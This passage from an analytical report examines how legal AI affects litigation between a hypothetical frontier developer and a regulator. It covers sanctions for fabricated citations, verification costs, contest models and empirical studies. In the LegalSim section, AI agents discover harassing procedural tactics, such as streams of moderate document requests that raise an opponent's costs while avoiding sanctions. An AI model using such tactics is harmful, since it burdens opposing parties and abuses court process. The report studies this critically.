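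Appeals courts rely on a different rule, Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 38, which lets them award damages and costs when an appeal is frivolous. *Whiting* explains that an appeal can be frivolous because no argument could have won it, or because of the arguments the lawyers actually made. Under the second ground, a lawyer can be punished for citing fake cases even if real ones might have supported the client. The *Whiting* court used its inherent authority to impose further penalties, such as a fine, which required it to find bad faith.

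### From a warning to the end of a case

In *Whiting*, a case arising from a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee, the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in two lawyers' briefs. It ordered the lawyers to supply copies of every authority they had cited, say whether they had used AI and explain how they had checked their work. They refused and called the order void. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court fined each of them $15,000 and made them pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal and double its costs. The court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations, because lawyers must read and verify every citation, whatever its source. The client lost the appeal in a separate ruling.

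In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon ended the case over fake citations and other rule violations. The plaintiffs' summary judgment briefs cited invented cases, as the defendants repeatedly pointed out. The plaintiffs' lawyers then deleted the fake cases but left the legal arguments that had depended on them, which the court called a coverup. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the court struck the briefs, imposed a $15,500 sanction, ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to pay more than $94,000 of the defendants' fees, and dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring them again.

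Lawyers on both sides of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over attorney fees, filed briefs with invented citations. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the briefs with AI and a local lawyer signed them without checking. Judge Sharion Aycock noticed when she could not find some of the cases. In June 2026 she removed all four lawyers and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. The fines ranged from $1,000 to $3,500. She also cancelled the trial, according to 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial*. Both sides used the same kind of tool, and both ended up worse off because they lost their lawyers and their trial date.

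One of the out-of-state lawyers said she had not known AI could invent cases, and the judge did not believe her. eDiscovery Today's *Lawyers on Both Sides of a Case Cite Fake Hallucinated Cases* (2026) adds that a Louisiana court had sanctioned the same lawyer in April for two more filings with invented law. She had submitted them in March, two months after apologising to Aycock.

Most penalties are much lighter. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. In July 2026 a Seventh Circuit panel only told a lawyer to take more care over what the dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of bad citations, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. Lawyers who admit the mistake early tend to get lighter penalties. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and told her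 that she would probably have faced a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

Fake citations don't always decide the case, either. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers lose their credibility but still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

A struck brief or a dismissed case would hurt a frontier developer far more than a $15,000 fine, and the developer will appear before many of the same judges again. Some judges already doubt that small fines work. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, Judge Anna Manasco of Alabama wrote that inventing legal authority calls for much more than the usual reprimands and "modest fines". She removed three lawyers from a case over five made-up citations and made them send her order to all their clients.

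### How checking limits the gain in speed

Corvane's lawyers therefore have to check what their AI writes, which limits how much time it saves. Suppose that without AI, a brief with 40 citations takes them 50 hours to research and draft, plus 10 hours to check the citations at 15 minutes each. If AI makes research and drafting ten times faster, that work takes 5 hours but checking still takes 10, so they finish the brief in 15 hours instead of 60, or four times as fast. Even if research and drafting took no time, they could finish it at most six times as fast.

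The gain could also be smaller. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, which are harder to verify. The table shows what happens if the AI's draft has 80 citations. The last row assumes a second AI clears 60 of them and a lawyer checks the other 20.

| How the brief is written | Drafting | Checking by lawyers | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
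| By people, 40 citations | 50 hours | 10 hours | 60 hours | – |
| By AI, 40 citations | 5 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours | 4 times |
| By AI, 80 citations | 5 hours | 20 hours | 25 hours | 2.4 times |
| By AI, 80 citations, with an AI checker | 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours | 6 times |

Skipping the citation check would be reckless. If each citation in a 40-citation brief had a 1.23 percent chance of being false, the lowest rate in the ChatGPT test, and the errors were independent, the brief would have a 39 percent chance of containing at least one false citation. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57 percent, the chance would be 93 percent.

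*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking because they stand to lose more by skipping the check than by doing it. Fines alone can't explain this, because ten hours of checking at $300 an hour costs $3,000, the same as the median sum in Vaquill's count, and a lawyer who doesn't check may never be caught. The threat of suspension, lost clients or a dismissed case has to provide the rest of the deterrent.

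Checking citations costs money, but it goes faster when more lawyers share the work. Ten lawyers can check 40 citations in an hour by taking four each. Corvane can afford that, while a small agency office may have to assign one lawyer to it for a full day. A rule that everyone must verify their citations therefore requires the same hours of work from both sides but delays the poorer side more.

False citations also create work for the opponent. In a Texas bankruptcy case in 2026, lawyers and paralegals spent 44.6 hours responding to motions that contained invented authority, at a cost of $29,877. The judge made the lawyer who filed the motions pay, along with his clients. If courts reliably shift costs this way, a litigant gains little from trying to overwhelm its opponent with unverified briefs.

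### Letting AI do the checking

If AI could check citations as well as a lawyer can, most of this limit on speed would disappear. A program can already check easily whether a case exists by looking up the volume and page. Checking what a case stands for is harder, but the models that return probabilities cost Demir only a few cents per thousand questions. When Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if one of these models agreed, the number of wrong citations halved.

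Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations and tested whether fourteen AI model configurations would catch the errors. They caught 93 to 100 percent when Verma substituted an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. They often approved a page that was on the right topic but did not support the point. Stricter instructions helped them catch more errors but also produced more false alarms.

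Liu and colleagues gave AI agents search tools and excerpts from briefs with planted errors. An agent using GPT-5 found 84 percent of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 63 percent, and about a quarter of its warnings were false alarms. Some of these failures had little to do with the models' ability. More than a third of the missed errors the researchers examined occurred because GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps, and page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis. A newer model with a higher step limit and full access to both databases should do considerably better.

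The errors that AI misses most often are among the least dangerous. In *Whiting*, the court did not count typos and sloppy citations, so a wrong page number alone is unlikely to bring a sanction. Misstating what a case decided is much more serious, and the GPT-5 agent caught 83 percent of those errors. That is useful for a first pass, but a lawyer who relied on it alone would still miss about one in six.

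The record of sanctions is mostly evidence of careless use. In many cases the lawyers admitted that they had not looked up what they cited, and most of the Americans on Charlotin's list had no lawyer. Buying a better product is not enough to prevent invented citations, since a lawyer in another Sixth Circuit case had used CoCounsel, a legal tool from Westlaw's owner. But a frontier developer with a large legal team, its own models and subscriptions to both databases has the means to avoid them. Corvane could also run its checker on the Model Safety Office's briefs. A single invented case there would give it grounds for a sanctions motion, which the agency's few lawyers would have to spend days answering.

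## How a lead in legal skill changes the odds of winning

The value of a lead in legal skill depends on how strongly judges respond to good legal work and on how the other side reacts. Economists study both with a contest model, a formula for each side's chance of winning based on its effort, its effectiveness and the merits. Gordon Tullock, who developed the standard version, also applied this reasoning to trials in 1975. Farmer and Pecorino (1999), in *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game*, point out that civil trials differ from other such contests because the objective merits affect who wins, and because a plaintiff can choose not to sue or a defendant not to defend.

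### The formula

Suppose Corvane sues to overturn the sixty-day rule, and winning is worth $40 million to each side. Let m be Corvane's odds on the merits, which are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing when the sides are evenly matched. In an even case m is 1, and in a case that Corvane would win 20 percent of the time m is 0.25.

Corvane's advantage in effectiveness per dollar is k. If one dollar of its legal work sways the court as much as two dollars of the agency's, k is 2. Responsiveness, written r, is how strongly the decision reacts to differences in the parties' legal work. When r is 0 the judge follows the merits alone, and when r is 1 doubling one side's work doubles its odds. If Corvane spends x dollars and the agency spends y, then:

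odds that Corvane wins = m × (k × x ÷ y)^r

With equal stakes, both sides end up spending the same amount. Then x and y cancel, which leaves:

odds that Corvane wins = m × k^r

The proof for r = 1 starts with Corvane's chance of winning, which is mkx ÷ (mkx + y). One more dollar from Corvane raises that chance by mky ÷ (mkx + y)², and one more dollar from the agency lowers it by mkx ÷ (mkx + y)². Each side keeps spending until its last dollar buys one dollar's worth of extra chance, so each of these two expressions, multiplied by $40 million, must equal 1. The expressions are identical except that the first has y on top and the second has x, so this is possible only if x and y are equal.

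For any r, each side spends r × p × (1 − p) × $40 million, where p is Corvane's chance of winning. If the case is even and r is 1, each side spends $10 million. This holds if each side pays its own costs, knows the odds, has enough money and chooses its budget without seeing the other's.

This equilibrium always exists when r is 1 or less. When r is higher, it exists only if r times the stronger side's chance of winning is no more than 1. Otherwise the weaker side expects to lose money by fighting and would do better to drop out. But the stronger side could then stop spending, which would tempt the weaker side back, so no pair of fixed budgets is stable. With r at 1.5, this happens in an even case once k passes about 1.6. So in a very responsive court, even a modest lead could make an opponent doubt whether to fight.

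### What the numbers look like

The table gives Corvane's chance of winning for different leads.

| Corvane's advantage (k) | Even case, r = 1 | Even case, r = 0.3 | 20% case, r = 1 | 20% case, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal tools) | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 55% | 33% | 24% |
| 10 | 91% | 67% | 71% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% | 96% | 50% |

The court's responsiveness, r, matters as much as the size of the lead. A tenfold advantage in a court with r at 0.3 is worth about the same as a twofold advantage in a court with r at 1. Even a large advantage leaves a very weak case likely to lose. If Corvane has a 1 percent chance on the merits, a tenfold advantage with r at 1 raises that chance to only about 9 percent.

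A decisive edge requires more than one likely win. If Corvane had to win five independent contests to get what it wanted, a 91 percent chance in each would give it only a 62 percent chance of winning them all. But if a single win were enough, and each attempt had a 20 percent chance with equal tools, five independent attempts would produce at least one win 67 percent of the time. With k at 2 and r at 1, that would rise to 87 percent. Real attempts are rarely independent, because later courts tend to follow earlier ones.

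Nobody has measured k or r for legal AI, and benchmark scores can't substitute for either. Suppose Corvane's lawyers use AI to write and check a brief in 15 hours, while the agency's lawyers take 60 hours without it. If the briefs are equally good and an hour costs the same on both sides, k is 4 for that task. Corvane would then win an even case 80 percent of the time if r is 1, but only 60 percent of the time if r is 0.3. The lower figure may be more accurate for appeals, because courts limit the length of briefs and extra research helps a judge only up to a point.

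*Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) uses a related formula to examine when litigation gives just results at low cost. This depends on how much the parties' efforts affect the outcome compared with who was really at fault. A high r is therefore a problem for justice as well as for a regulator with weaker tools.

Stronger advocacy can also help a court reach the right answer. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the judge and both parties in 30 real Chinese civil cases. The average score for agreement with the real judgment was 5.47. It rose to 5.82 with a stronger plaintiff and fell to 4.91 with a stronger defendant. The researchers suggest that a plaintiff who argues clearly makes it easier for the judge to identify the claims and remedies. The experiment did not measure who won more often.

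### When both sides have the same tools

If the Model Safety Office gets tools as good as Corvane's, k returns to 1, and Corvane's chance of winning an even case with r at 1 falls from 91 percent to 50 percent.

But neither side saves any money. Suppose legal work costs $500 an hour and each side spends $10 million on 20,000 hours. AI then cuts the price of the same work to $50. A dollar now buys each side ten times as much work, so k is still 1 and the odds stay the same. Spending depends only on r, the odds and the stakes, none of which has changed, so each side still spends $10 million, which now buys 200,000 hours' worth of work. If only one side cut back to 20,000 hours, its opponent would have ten times as much work in front of the judge.

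Curl and colleagues describe this arms race and add that hourly billing encourages it, because law firms earn more when they do more work. They find something similar in contracts, where merger agreements grew from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. However, one scholar they cite argues that the extra pages deal with real new risks.

Total spending stays the same only because the formula depends on the ratio of the two sides' work and sets no limit on how much work is useful. Curl and colleagues accept that there may be a limit, since some legal doctrines are only so complicated and courts often restrict the length of filings. If work beyond 20,000 hours doesn't help, AI would cut each side's bill from $10 million to $1 million. Spending across the legal system could still rise, because cheaper lawsuits make more disputes worth litigating. Curl and colleagues cite an estimate by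 the law professor Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold.

### What happened when discovery went digital

Curl and colleagues' main historical evidence for the arms race is discovery, the stage where the two sides exchange documents. Computers made documents much easier to search, which could have made discovery cheaper, but companies also began to keep far more of them, so lawyers could request more and overwhelm their opponents with more. The tactic is older than computers. One legal team printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them nearly unreadable and to sicken the other side's lawyers.

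Fortune 200 companies reported that their average litigation costs, counting only cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Discovery accounts for roughly a third to a half of litigation costs when the parties use it. A trade association for civil defence lawyers estimated that parties produced more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

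These figures only weakly support the argument. The cost data end in 2008, long before modern AI. The costs are per company, so they could have risen because companies had more big cases or more money was at stake. They also include all litigation, not just discovery, and nobody knows what discovery would have cost without computers. The page estimate comes from defence lawyers, whose clients often have to produce the documents. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited for firm causal claims, and cite the law professor Alexandra Lahav, who thinks discovery is less of a problem than lawyers claim.

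The contest model predicts steady spending unless the stakes, the odds or responsiveness change, so it does not predict a rise of 74 percent either. The discovery figures are good evidence that better technology need not make litigation cheaper, but they can't show that an arms race cancelled the savings, and they don't measure who won.

### Testing the model on human lawyers

Disputes where only some parties have lawyers can test the model, because a side with a lawyer has a lead in legal skill over a side without one. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl studied pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two offers.

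In 814 cases between employers and unions, employers won 41 percent of the time when neither side had a lawyer and 45 percent when both did. They won 71 percent when only they had a lawyer and 19 percent when only the union did. A lawyer therefore helped whether or not the other side had one, and the advantage cancelled out only when both sides hired one. An employer facing a union with a lawyer could raise its chance of winning from 19 to 45 percent by hiring its own.

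Hiring a lawyer was also worth the money for each side. A lawyer cost a union about $5,000 a case and an employer up to $15,000, while a permanent 1 percent pay rise was worth $2,000 to $3,000 per officer. Ashenfelter and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by hiring a lawyer whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. In 1978 both sides had lawyers in 30 percent of cases, and by the mid-1990s each side used one in roughly 90 percent.

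The contest model fits these results surprisingly well. Having a lawyer multiplied an employer's odds of winning by about 3.5 and a union's by about 3.0. If the effects multiply, as the model assumes, employers should win 45 percent of cases when both sides have lawyers, and they did. Ashenfelter and colleagues also reproduce results from three other kinds of dispute, and the last column of the table applies the same calculation to each.

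| Dispute and outcome | Neither side has a lawyer | Only this side has one | Only the other side has one | Both have one | Model's prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey pay disputes, employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% | 45% |
| Dismissal grievances, union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% | 66% |
| California custody disputes, mother gets custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% | 66% |
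| Pittsburgh civil claims, share of the claim awarded to the plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% | 49% |

The model fits the Pittsburgh figures poorly. Those figures are shares of a claim, not chances of winning, but they do show the cost of an arms race. A plaintiff who pays a lawyer a third of the award keeps about 43 percent of the claim when both sides have lawyers, compared with 60 percent when neither does. The table also shows that the two sides' advantages need not cancel exactly, since unions in dismissal cases did 8 points better when both sides had lawyers than when neither did.

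None of these studies assigned lawyers at random. A lawyer may turn down a weak case, and a father who hires one may want custody more than a father who doesn't. In the New Jersey study, parties with lawyers might have made more reasonable offers. Ashenfelter and colleagues therefore compared cases with similar offers and found that a lawyer still raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

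The explanation for why hiring a lawyer first helps also applies to a lead in AI. The New Jersey proceedings took several months and often a year or more, and each side could see whether the other had a lawyer and respond. If the response were instant, hiring first would bring no advantage. Likewise, a lead in AI matters only until the other side matches it.

### When chance picks the lawyer

Philadelphia provides a better test because its way of assigning lawyers was close to random. Starting in 1993, the city assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defenders' office and the other four to private lawyers chosen by judges. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Many defendants later changed lawyers, so the researchers compared the groups by original assignment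 and adjusted for how many had switched.

Compared with the private lawyers, public defenders cut the share of clients who received a life sentence by 16 percentage points, from 26 percent. They also cut expected prison time by about two and a half years, from eleven years. The murder conviction rate fell by 11 percentage points, from 56.5 percent, but that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers found no significant effect on whether a defendant was convicted of any charge, which happened in about 80 percent of cases.

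The effect of legal skill seems to vary within a single case. Better lawyers roughly tripled a defendant's odds of avoiding a life sentence but had little or no effect on the odds of avoiding conviction. Much of the difference in life sentences probably came from plea bargains, since clients of public defenders were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty. Skilled lawyers may help most by recognising which cases to settle, an ability that a test of written briefs would not measure.

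The gap in the study also reflects differences in money and incentives, not just skill. Public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs, and had investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses. A private lawyer received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, and needed a judge's approval to pay an expert. Money and incentives might also account for part of the gap between a frontier developer and a regulator.

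Anderson and Heaton estimated a 16-point effect on life sentences using random assignment, but only a 5-point effect when they used the ordinary method of comparing similar defendants who had different lawyers. The New Jersey figures could be wrong by a similar amount, in either direction.

The disputes in these studies differ greatly from a fight between a frontier developer and the US government, where both sides already have good lawyers. The studies suggest that a large gap in skill or resources can triple a side's odds, but employers still lost 29 percent of the time when only they had a lawyer.

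### Advantages that equal tools leave in place

Two sides with the same AI can still be badly matched, most simply because one cares more about winning. In the contest model, each side spends in proportion to what it has at stake. With equal tools and r at 1, if the rule matters four times as much to Corvane as to the agency, Corvane spends four times as much and wins an even case 80 percent of the time. The agency would need to be four times as effective to bring the odds back to even. A difference in stakes can also favour the government, which may care more about a precedent that covers every frontier developer than Corvane cares about one model. *Rent seeking with asymmetric players* (Salkin, 2013) shows in a similar model that total spending depends on the stakes, each side's effectiveness and who moves first.

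A fixed budget can matter even more. Suppose both sides value the case at $40 million but the agency can spend only $1 million. With equal tools and r at 1, Corvane does best by spending about $5.3 million, which gives it an 84 percent chance of winning an even case. If Corvane also has a tenfold advantage in effectiveness, it needs only $1.9 million to win 95 percent of the time.

Cheaper AI helps the agency catch up only if there is a limit to how much legal work is useful. Without such a limit, if the price of legal work falls by 90 percent for both sides, the agency's $1 million buys ten times as much work, but so does Corvane's money, and Corvane still wins 84 percent of the time. With a limit, once both sides can afford all the work that could help, Corvane's extra $4.3 million gives it no advantage. Page limits therefore protect a poorer litigant more as legal work gets cheaper.

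Corvane can also choose its cases. Suppose it objects to ten rules, and its chances of overturning them on the merits run from 5 to 50 percent in steps of 5. Suing over all ten would give it an average chance of 27.5 percent, while suing over only the three it is most likely to overturn would raise the average to 45 percent. Galanter saw the same kind of selection in the Solicitor General's appeals. An AI that predicts outcomes well makes this choice easier. The agency can run the same predictions, but once it has issued the rules, it can't decide which ones Corvane will challenge. The AI helps the agency most before it issues the rules, when it can still find and fix the weak ones.

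A challenger can also often choose among several courts. This raises m, because the same case may have better odds before some judges than others, so it helps even when both sides have the same AI. How much it helps depends on the rules for assigning judges. In New Jersey, each side could veto arbitrators, which kept out anyone consistently biased. Lawyers still changed the results of dismissal grievances after researchers allowed for differences between arbitrators, so picking a friendly arbitrator can't be the main reason lawyers helped there.

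Private information is harder to equalise. If one of Corvane's safety tests went badly, its lawyers can plan around the result from the first day, but the agency's AI cannot use a document it has never seen. Discovery is meant to correct this, but it relies on Corvane to search its own files and hand over the evidence against it. Curl and colleagues describe this as making a litigant act as its opponent's agent.

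In some cases only one side takes part. The number of debt collection lawsuits in the United States grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and more than 70 percent of the defendants lose by default. An AI system could help them respond, but many states forbid anyone without a law licence to give legal advice. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with New York's response form and won a court order protecting the work, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2025. Equally good AI tools don't give both sides equal odds if the law stops one side from using them.

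### Winning by making the fight expensive

A litigant can also win a better settlement by raising its opponent's costs. The contest model leaves this out because it assumes every case goes to a decision. Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* also sets settlement aside to study spending at trial.

Suppose the government seeks a $10 million fine from Corvane, each side has an even chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $1 million. The government should accept any settlement above $4 million, since a trial would bring it $5 million on average, minus $1 million in costs. Corvane should pay anything up to $6 million. If they split the difference, Corvane pays $5 million. Now suppose Corvane's tactics raise the government's costs to $3 million without changing the odds of winning. The government should then accept anything above $2 million, and if they again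 split the difference, Corvane pays $4 million, which is $1 million less than before.

Cheap AI could weaken this tactic. If AI cut every cost in the example by nine-tenths, the midpoint would be $4.9 million and Corvane would save only $100,000. But if Corvane responded by sending ten times as many documents and motions, the government's costs would return to $3 million and the midpoint would be close to $4 million again. The result depends on whether AI cuts the cost of creating legal work more than the cost of dealing with it. AI is well suited to reading a million irrelevant documents, but the government might still need people to check the ones it picks out, question witnesses and attend hearings.

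### A simulation of procedural tactics

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) tested whether AI agents would discover tactics like these without being told to use them. In the simulation, a plaintiff and a defendant take turns choosing from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, asking for sanctions or offering to settle. Coded rules add costs and temporarily block some moves. The judge's decisions are based on probabilities. A permissive judge grants 65 percent of motions and seldom imposes sanctions, while a strict one grants 35 percent and imposes them more readily.

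Badhe compared four kinds of player. The first followed a fixed script. The second asked the language model GPT-4o for each move. The third used a simple learning program to pick a general tactic, such as delay, and then asked GPT-4o for a move to fit. The fourth was a small neural network trained over 300 games against the fixed script and rewarded for adding to its opponent's burden.

Some players found harmful sequences of moves that broke no rule. One player made repeated, moderate document requests and mixed them with settlement offers. Each request raised the opponent's costs, but none was large enough to risk a sanction.

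The scores are harder to interpret because the two measures rank the players differently. With a settlement counted as half a win, the trained network won 74 percent of its games, the tactic-picker 57 percent, GPT-4o alone 43 percent and the fixed script 25 percent. Badhe also rated the players on games in which each played all the others. The tactic-picker came first with 99.6 and GPT-4o second with 95.9. The trained network got −97.6, almost the same as the fixed script's −97.9. The network had an advantage only over the script it had trained against, so its high win rate may show little about how it would do against other opponents.

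In this simulation, at least, the players that imposed the most cost and delay on their opponents did not win most often. The fixed script scored about 24 on Badhe's measure of such pressure and had the lowest win rate, while the trained network scored about 1 and had the highest.

Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably reduced the pressure, but the reported figures do not support this. The average score was 24.6 when sanctions were least likely and 25.7 when they were most likely, a difference well within the margin of error. The simulation has other large limitations. The players never write an argument or present evidence, the judge never learns, and Badhe did not compare the results with real cases. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. The experiment shows that simple agents can find abusive tactics within coded rules, but not how often such tactics would work in a real court,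 where a judge can notice the pattern.

### Rules against abusive tactics

American judges have several ways to stop a party from winning by raising costs. Rule 11, the basis for many of the sanctions over invented citations, also forbids filing papers to harass an opponent, cause unnecessary delay or needlessly increase costs. Under Rule 26, lawyers who sign discovery requests and responses must certify that they have no such purpose. The rule also limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case, so a judge can refuse a demand for every email Corvane has sent in ten years.

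AI could weaken the proportionality rule. A request that would have cost $5 million to answer might cost $50,000 with AI, and a judge may then consider it reasonable. Curl and colleagues warn that judges could respond to cheaper document review by allowing broader discovery, which would keep the total cost high. The slow series of moderate requests in LegalSim would also be hard to stop, because each one looks proportional on its own.

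A federal judge can deal with the pattern by using Rule 53 to appoint a special master, a neutral person who can supervise the whole discovery process and settle disputes as they arise. The judge can also appoint a neutral expert, paid by both parties, under Rule 706 of the evidence rules. If Corvane and the agency disagreed about what a safety test showed, this expert could explain it to the judge, and each side would gain less from hiring five experts of its own.

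These powers move an American court a little closer to the inquisitorial systems of continental Europe, where the judge investigates more. Tullock preferred those systems because he thought adversarial trials drive both sides to spend too much. Parisi, in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treats the two systems as ends of a scale and looks for the best point on it. In the contest model, r is lower when the judge relies less on what the parties present, so a lead in legal AI is worth less in that court.

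Courts can also make one side pay the other's legal fees. If the loser always paid, a litigant with a weak case would have more reason to stay out of court. But because the loser would owe both sides' fees, both sides may spend more on a close case. Farmer and Pecorino found that the argument for such a rule depends heavily on how legal spending affects the chance of winning.

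## Judges, the AI tools they use and how easily these are persuaded

How much a litigant gains from better legal work depends partly on who reads it. In American courts a human judge decides the case, but the judge or a law clerk may first use AI to research the law or summarise the briefs. If good arguments sway that AI too, a party with better legal AI has more influence over both the judge and the judge's tools.

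### How federal judges use AI

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent used one weekly or daily. The most widely used tools were Westlaw's AI research products (38 percent) and ChatGPT (29 percent). Only one judge had tried Claude. Thirty percent used AI for legal research, far more than for any other task. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about specific uses, five said AI informed their decisions and two said they used it to make decisions.

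These figures are rough. Fifteen judges who had used one of the listed tools also chose the answer "I don't use AI in my work", so some of the 60 percent barely use it. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, and others may have understated their use. Only six appeals court judges answered, so there is little evidence about the courts that would review Corvane's challenge to the sixty-day rule. Use has probably grown in the year since.

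Some judges did not know whether or how their staff used AI. One judge said a clerk had finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI's memo were fake.

Each judge sets the rules on AI for their own chambers. About 20 percent ban it, 18 percent discourage it, a third allow it and 24 percent have no official policy. The judiciary as a whole has only interim guidance, which a task force in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts issued in July 2025. According to Ho and Martin, the guidance covers the use, purchase and security of AI tools and cautions against delegating core judicial functions to them. The courts have not published it. Only 39 percent of the judges surveyed recalled court administrators offering them AI training.

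Two federal judges have acknowledged that their staff used AI to draft orders containing invented material. One order attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when the court had granted them. Such errors can do more harm than a fabricated citation in a lawyer's brief, because an order binds the parties until the judge corrects it or a higher court overturns it.

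Judges are trying AI to draft jury instructions and prepare questions for hearings, but they still lag behind lawyers in adopting it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. Justice Barrett has said that she does not use generative AI because it would be insecure.

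TaxProf Blog points out that advocates also have more data to work with. A justice may hear 70 cases a term for more than twenty years, and every question is public, while most Supreme Court advocates argue only five to twenty cases. An AI can therefore learn far more about a justice than about an advocate.

### Courts that build their own tools

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes how courts in Brazil have gone further and built their own generative AI systems. The Rio de Janeiro state court has one that drafts decisions from the case file and earlier rulings, and the Supreme Court has one that drafts summaries of its opinions. A national rule from March 2025 allows this kind of help but requires a person to review the text. It also forbids judges to ask an AI how they should decide a case.

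China's Supreme People's Court introduced a national AI system called FaXin in 2024. It alerts a supervisor whenever a judge's decision differs from the AI's recommendation, and these records feed into the judge's performance review. This gives judges a reason to follow the AI, even though the parties can't see the data or algorithms behind its recommendations. A government that controls such a system could influence thousands of rulings without arguing a case. South Korea's Supreme Court is spending more than $7 million to develop its own sentencing model using internal court data.

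### Four AI advocates before twenty AI judges

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how easily legal arguments sway an AI. Persuadability is how far a judge's decision depends on who argues the case when the merits stay the same. A judge must be somewhat persuadable or hearings would be pointless, but if a judge is too persuadable, the better advocate wins regardless of the merits.

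The study used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates, and each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. For half of these arguments, the model had also seen a summary of what the real lawyers argued.

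In each trial, an AI judge read the facts, the legal question and an argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and then named the winner. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and ran 24,000 trials in total. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so no advocate consistently got the stronger case. If the judges had decided only on the merits, each advocate would have won about half the time.

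Suppose two advocates meet n times, and one wins m₁ of those trials while the other wins m₂. Then:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Persuadability lies between 0 and 0.5. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25) ÷ 200, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate, here 75 percent. Suttle and Lillis also averaged the measure across all six pairings of advocates.

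The stronger advocate in a pairing had an advantage before every AI judge, winning on average between 58 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time. The table shows six of the set-ups. Its first two columns of figures come from trials in which the advocates had not seen the real lawyers' arguments, and the last two come from follow-up tests.

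| AI judge | Stronger advocate wins, average | Stronger advocate wins, most lopsided pairing | Results that changed when the order was reversed | Decisions that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the follow-up tests) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
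| DeepSeek, reasoning | 69% | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Chance inflates the lowest averages. Each pairing had about 100 trials, and even if the judge ignored the arguments, one advocate would usually win a few more than the other. This alone would produce an average persuadability of about 0.04, or a win rate of 54 percent. The differences between judges are still large enough to matter. Across both sets of trials, the stronger advocate won 66 to 70 percent of the time when the judge was one of the two DeepSeek set-ups, which use open-weight models, and 60 to 63 percent when it was a large closed model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

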